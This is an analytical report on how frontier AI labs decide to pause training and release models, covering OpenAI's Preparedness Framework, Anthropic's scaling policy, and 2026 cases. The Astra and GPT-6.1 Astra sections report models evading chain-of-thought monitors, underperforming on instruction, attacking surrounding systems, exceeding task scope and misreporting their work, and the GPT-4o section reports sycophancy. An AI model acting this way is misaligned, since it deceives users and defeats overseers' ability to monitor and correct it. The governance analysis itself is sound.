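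OpenAI also wants a written argument before a run begins. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* reports that Altman wrote on 14 September that OpenAI was preparing explicit safety assessments ahead of training runs it expected to raise capabilities significantly. He explained that older safety policies were written when the main worry was releasing a finished model. The November post also required safety cases with stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety justification.

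A team that needs approval before starting a training run has to show that its plan is safe enough, whereas a safety reviewer who wants to stop a run in progress has to show that something is wrong. How much the approval requirement constrains the team depends on who gives the approval. Since it is unclear which safety determinations reach the Safety Advisory Group, research leaders may be able to approve some of their own work.

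### Why one lab hesitates to stop alone

A lab can usually resume a training run from a saved copy, so it loses more time than work by pausing. But the lost time matters when rivals are close. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Dario Amodei as calling a six-week delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

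Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' choice between slowing down and racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each make this choice. Each lab that slows down gives both labs a safety benefit *s*. A lab that slows down alone also loses *c* to its rival, and a lab that races alone gains *g*.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
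|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 2*s* | *s* − *c* |
| **Lab races** | *s* + *g* | 0 |

If *c* and *g* are both larger than *s*, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. For example, if *s* = 2 and *c* = *g* = 3, each lab gets 4 when both slow. When only one slows, it gets −1 and the other gets 5. Both labs therefore race, and each gets 0.

The table is too simple because it treats slowing as all or nothing. OpenAI stopped alone twice, for days or weeks, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if its safety work fell short. Labs seem willing to accept a small *c*, though it is harder to tell how small.

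Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run or can check when it begins. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as an example of caution. The shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds were due to buy them anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors feared the delay would harm Anthropic's position.

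Amodei wants other labs to take part in any longer slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that an extra year or two would be much more useful now that researchers can see what goes wrong in current models. He worries about how much AI contributes to building its successors, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face breach, could take over the entire internet. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, limits agreed among labs in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

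*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments for training as well as release, and let regulators block a training run if a lab's safeguards had not kept up with its models. It also proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

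Competition law may make it harder for labs to slow down together, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back production. Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law discourages labs from working together even on safety. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. Altman does not think the labs need to wait for an answer before they adopt common standards for monitoring and safety. Each could publish its own rules and invite others to copy them, although a promise that a lab can withdraw at any time reassures its rivals less.

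### A common limit and how to measure it

Altman and Brockman proposed a shared limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want labs to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to cross each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They also want a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve. They said the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position and cited it as a reason for common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman calling it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

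The first threshold would concern whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. Pachocki had suggested a week earlier that labs should not pass it until they reach a definite milestone, such as a successor to the present practice of reading a model's written reasoning. To place the threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is

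*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word or part of a word that actually came next, and *N* is the number of predictions. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, taken from its own code. A later model, which began to solve open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct continuation rose from about 37% to 47%.

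Pachocki expects further surprising abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which would leave little time to negotiate a limit. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

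Loss has a serious weakness as a limit because it describes a model before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf and published its loss curve. He values loss as a research measure but thinks a limit would need more than loss. IT之家 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models and their scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capability.

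| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It might also have pushed labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score rather than do the task as intended. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining and is hard to compare between labs because they use different test texts. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which were measured on its private code.

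Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build the next one. This combination would be harder to evade than a single numerical limit, but it gives labs more to argue about when one of them approaches a limit. With a single number, it would at least be clear when a lab had crossed the limit, provided somebody could check the number.

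### The case against slowing down

Some opponents suspect the motives of those asking for rules. The *Washington Examiner* argued in *Anthropic Armageddon* that regulation of the kind Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large labs with many lawyers to write the rules to suit themselves, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

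A lab's commercial interest in a rule is a good reason to look at who the rule would burden, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. A waiting period for new frontier models would mainly burden the few labs that build them, including Anthropic. Licensing and audits could be harder on a newcomer, which has less revenue to pay for them. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer, because an agency that can stop a training run would depend on the labs for much of its information, as a board does.

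The other common objection is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They save computing power by learning from American models' outputs and copying proven methods. A slowdown in the United States would leave them less to copy, and they are also short of chips. The analysis concludes that limits on American labs' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

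On those figures, a six-week delay across all American labs would shorten the American lead by about a fifth if Chinese labs kept their present speed, and by less if they slowed down too. A delay at one American lab might not shorten that lead at all, because Chinese labs could still learn from the others. But the lab would lose ground to its American rivals. Google, for instance, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last one 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay.

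## The written procedures for releasing a model

On paper, a lab's frontier safety policy determines who may approve the release of a trained model and what evidence they should see first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the procedure in enough detail to follow from beginning to end.

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented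 danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through the procedure, as does a major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the procedure applies, one of the few decisions the framework leaves to it.

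The work starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score at which a model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to learn how much a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It weighs all the evidence together, so a high test score alone does not determine its conclusion.

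A model that has crossed a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. If the danger is that a novice could make a weapon, they might argue that the model refuses such requests, that monitoring would catch people who get round the refusals, or that only vetted users will have access. They must also consider whether the model could cause the harm on its own. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need little new testing.

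The SAG can then reach one of three findings. If it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, it recommends release. If it is unsure, it can ask for more evidence that they work. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a different form of release. The list does not include recommending against release outright, although asking for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build would have much the same effect. The group is also supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

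OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports about it. The board can reverse the decision or order a different one.

### Who can ignore whom

The clauses that matter most for control are in an appendix. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also act without the SAG. OpenAI adds that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", meaning that it cannot block a release by withholding or delaying its advice.

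This arrangement makes one identifiable person responsible for the outcome and keeps a slow committee from delaying an urgent response to a newly discovered danger. But members who want another term have some reason to avoid giving unwelcome advice, and a chief executive who expects such advice can decide before receiving it.

The SAG may still have considerable real authority. A chief executive who has not studied the test results will usually follow the group that has, for the reasons Aghion and Tirole give. The staff who write the two reports have similar influence over the SAG.

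OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group would probably have to explain the decision to colleagues. Outsiders would find it harder to notice, because although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, its list of what it will publish does not include the SAG's recommendation.

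Under the framework, only the board can overturn the chief executive's decision, and it does so after the decision is made. The framework does not require leadership to wait for the SSC before releasing a model. OpenAI wrote the framework before its October 2025 restructuring, so it understates the SSC's current power to halt a release and does not specify which of OpenAI's two boards can reverse a decision.

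AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, the reviewer argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so two people could read the same report, disagree about what is sufficient, and both be following the framework.

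### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not made that update by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised that the framework would "evolve".

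The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework as already under way. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI described its new safety reviews in a post on 18 November but does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by then. The April 2025 text therefore remains the fullest published account of who decides, and the newer rules are spread across several posts.

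Some of those rules put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under the August arrangements, if monitoring of a training run or test detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In the release procedure, by contrast, leadership can go ahead with a release whatever the SAG has found.

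The November post says the SAG "may" review safety determinations, which is looser than the framework, under which the group reviews every release in scope. OpenAI may have chosen this wording only because it now requires more reviews, many of them perhaps too minor for the group, but a new framework would need to specify which ones the group must review.

### Who answers to the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The responsible company is OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company is the legal provider of the models in the EU, and its board oversees their risks for EU purposes.

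OpenAI refers readers back to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of release decisions. The Irish company could therefore be held responsible for a release that the chief executive in San Francisco approved. Its directors have a duty of oversight but no explicit veto.

The legal document's threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI left out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

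California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Even a series of such fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it also remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer has a separate framework for legal compliance, the regulator may be unable to enforce promises that go beyond the law. Anthropic, too, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025.

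### Anthropic's procedure

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the task with a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its safety policy in force from May 2025, the two reached conclusions about a model's risks, and the company sought feedback on those conclusions. The officer's duties included approving relevant decisions on training and release and making sure the policy had enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer helped make decisions or checked decisions made by others. An officer who did both would have to challenge choices they had helped make.

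Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. The company describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. The main new document is the Risk Report, which covers what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm and what protects against that harm. Anthropic must also explain in the report whether it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. It publishes these reports with some passages removed and aims to have outside experts review them.

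In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also now brief the trustees regularly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the board and the trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it is based partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create.

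Anthropic also recommends rules for the whole industry. One is that, once AI can automate most AI research, labs should have controls strong enough to prevent any insider, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on internal use. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, but it does plan to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

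### Twelve policies compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven described how they would protect model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did all of these things, and xAI did all except state conditions for halting development.

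METR checked which elements were present. Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much each of the same twelve companies had committed to. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

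Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian company, to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the group's best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
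| Best commitment on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

Ten of the twelve companies earned at least half marks for describing how they decide whether to go ahead. The companies did much worse at providing ways to challenge that decision. Eight scored 0% on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff who had no part in a decision check whether the company followed its own rules. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%.

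Low scores are less damning than they look, because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Some high scores are also too generous. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the SAG, even though the company's leadership appoints the group and can act without it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed. They also could not score what companies did in practice, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, after promising to share such results.

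The order of companies in the middle also depends on the method. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before a major rewrite in February 2026.

The details behind the scores show more than the totals about who decides at the other four companies. Google DeepMind sets thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, but keeps a lot of discretion through phrases such as "if deemed necessary". It has no named risk executive or risk committee. Meta assigns decisions to a specific leadership team. xAI's rules for going ahead are vague, and it says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Microsoft is the clearest of the four about responsibility because it delegates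 authority over risk to designated senior executives, though it does not clearly define the duties of its Chief Responsible AI Officer.

The next table summarizes these arrangements. The entries for the last four companies reflect their 2025 policies. The boards in the fourth column, apart from OpenAI's, can reverse a decision because boards can generally overrule managers, whether or not the safety policy includes this power.

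| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | SSC; the public, for major releases |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk is part of the case | Board | The trust, in regular briefings; the public, through Risk Reports |
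| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare its safety cases | No named risk executive or committee | Alphabet's board | Governments, which it "aims" to inform of serious public dangers |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Meta's board | The public, as far as the law requires |
| xAI | Staff with loosely described responsibility for risks | No clear rule | SpaceX's board | The public, through test results |
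| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model's abilities | Designated senior executives | Microsoft's board | The public, on the model's abilities and limits |

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before lowering them, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

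That last condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose they stop 99 of every 100 attempts at serious misuse and a rival's stop 80. OpenAI could let its own fall to 85 and remain more protective than the rival, although 15 attempts would succeed instead of one. It could argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since anyone it refused would use the rival's model. A third company could then make the same argument about both of them. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may collectively weaken their standards in this way when they measure risk against their competitors.

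The duty to announce the change is the best protection, because outsiders could then dispute the reasoning. But in the ordinary procedure, the SAG also considers the existing danger from other companies' releases when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement when this changes the decision. It also names no special approver for relaxing safeguards, so leadership presumably decides, as usual. Anthropic has a stricter rule, under which the board and the trust must approve any case based on marginal risk.

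METR quotes a similar comparison in Meta's policy. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the policy's critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability that other models already have might not count.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped its commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pause training more capable models if it could not. It now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It publishes its safety goals and will grade its progress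 towards them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

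The argument has some force, because a lab that would break its promise under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it, and a more modest plan may better predict what the company will do. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing, which is when Anthropic no longer wants to be bound by one. The conditional version works only if labs can verify what the others are doing. If each waits for proof that the others have slowed down, none will slow down first. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is confident enough about its competitors.

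In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. A freedom to pause leaves the people in charge with more discretion than a duty to pause does. An employee who wanted to stop a release under the old policy could point to a rule and report a violation of it, but under the new policy the employee may have to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise.

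### Who can change the rules

A lab can also escape a rule by rewriting it. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as giving the trust new powers over outside reviews, while others loosened it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

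Stelling and colleagues criticize some companies for weakening commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell sensible adjustment from retreat. Anthropic is less open to this criticism than most because it publishes old versions of its policy and a log of changes, so readers can see what it has given up and judge its reasons.

At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides whether to adopt them, so the person the procedure is meant to constrain can also change it. OpenAI's lawyers manage updates to the document that covers its legal duties, and the company presents important changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight". It must publish those changes and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not require either body's approval.

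## Release decisions in practice

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of severe harm and leaves everything else about a model to ordinary product review. In April 2025, the same month it published the framework's current version, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update caused a kind of problem that the framework does not mention.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

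OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company came to release an update that made its model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI staff had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

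A made-up example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 1 − 0.6*w*  flattering: 0.7 + 0.2*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.375. At *w* = 0.3 training still favours the honest answer, by 0.82 to 0.76, but at *w* = 0.4 it favours the flattering one, by 0.78 to 0.76. A team that raised the weight in small steps might see nothing wrong until the step that crossed 0.375.

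When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

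OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though avoiding it was part of the Model Spec. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mainly to track progress.

OpenAI released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and now says that decision was wrong. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

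The company has no obvious reason to invent an account of overriding its own testers, so the main facts are probably right. But it describes the failure as one of process and says that "we" made the decision. A reader cannot tell whether a product manager or the chief executive weighed the testers' doubts, or whether that person had spoken to any of the testers.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

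On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in Astra, which was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would slow development and expand its testing, and that it had told the White House it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI seems to have been deciding when to release Astra and with what protection. Three days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model. The company may have privately considered abandoning Astra, but it did not present that as an option.

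There was strong evidence that Astra could exploit software flaws. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

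OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough for such a model. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the models' own refusals, not the effect of other safeguards. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

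On 1 September OpenAI said in a post that the safeguards were sufficient and that a new round of adversarial testing was still under way. Two days later it released the model and reported that it had completed new rounds of testing. If the results had been bad, the company could still have postponed the launch, but only by retracting a public statement.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which the company had not mentioned on 1 September. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could escape detection, and when they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past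 the company's internal monitors.

This matters because monitoring the chain of thought was one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI responded that these failures occurred mostly when testers instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a reasonable case for release, but compared with the case for an easily monitored model, it relies more on the model behaving well and less on the company's ability to catch misbehaviour.

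OpenAI did not say who approved the release. It used the framework's test, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so presumably the chief executive or a delegate approved the release after the SAG made its recommendation. But neither of OpenAI's September posts mentions the SAG or the board committee that can halt a release. Altman wrote around the time of the launch that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. He may have been the person who accepted the remaining risk, but the quoted remarks do not establish that.

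### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back

On 28 September, less than four weeks after calling GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, OpenAI announced that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was not good enough to release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The article did not identify the evaluations.

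Jain gave two reasons. The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not report its work to them accurately enough. According to other accounts, it went beyond a task without asking and tried to use outside tools unsafely. The two failings are worse together, because a user who receives a false report of what the model did is unlikely to notice that it exceeded its instructions.

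GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, as it was less lazy than earlier models. CBS News quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. For example, a model asked to update a spreadsheet may find that it lacks permission to open the file. It would be lazy to give up without looking for a permitted way to do the job, but searching for a colleague's password would go beyond the task's scope.

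Siasat reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that staff advice influenced a refusal. But Siasat, CBS News and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays CNBC's reporting, all attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming the person or body that made it. Jain explained the decision publicly, so the safety staff probably at least agreed with it, but Jain may not have made it.

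Outsiders also do not know which rule the model failed, and two could explain the decision. One requires safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model itself if it has Critical cyber abilities, although deception is not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks for severe harm. The other is a promise OpenAI had made after the GPT-4o episode to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good.

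The refusal set OpenAI back, since it had planned an October launch and was to open its annual developer conference the next day. But the setback was limited, because the company had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and its spokesperson promised more soon. A release would also have been hard to defend at that moment, because OpenAI had just paused training after a series of incidents and Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace.

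Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model, while Siasat reported a delay. In practice OpenAI skipped that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Jain had said that models shipped to users face an "extremely high bar", which suggests a lower one for use inside the company. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

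### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The people who assess severe risks at OpenAI supply much of the evidence for its release decisions, so it matters whether they still work as a team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and assigned the work on biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams, though OpenAI disputes the report. Dent (2026) relayed the explanation that the change was part of a "streamlining" process, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

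After TNW published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to the article and pointed out that this division of the work by subject was not in dispute. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

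The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI kept the team's name and reporting line while spreading its members across other teams. Who can combine the evidence matters more for release decisions. TNW argues that no single team sees all of it any longer, but concedes that risk specialists may learn more, and act sooner, if they work alongside the engineers who build the models. On OpenAI's account, the evidence from the different teams comes together under Jain, the head of safety. That would give Jain considerable real authority over what the chief executive and the SAG learn, and make one executive's judgement a potential weak point.

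### Tests in India and a disputed rule

OpenAI ran an earlier release body, the Deployment Safety Board, jointly with Microsoft. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

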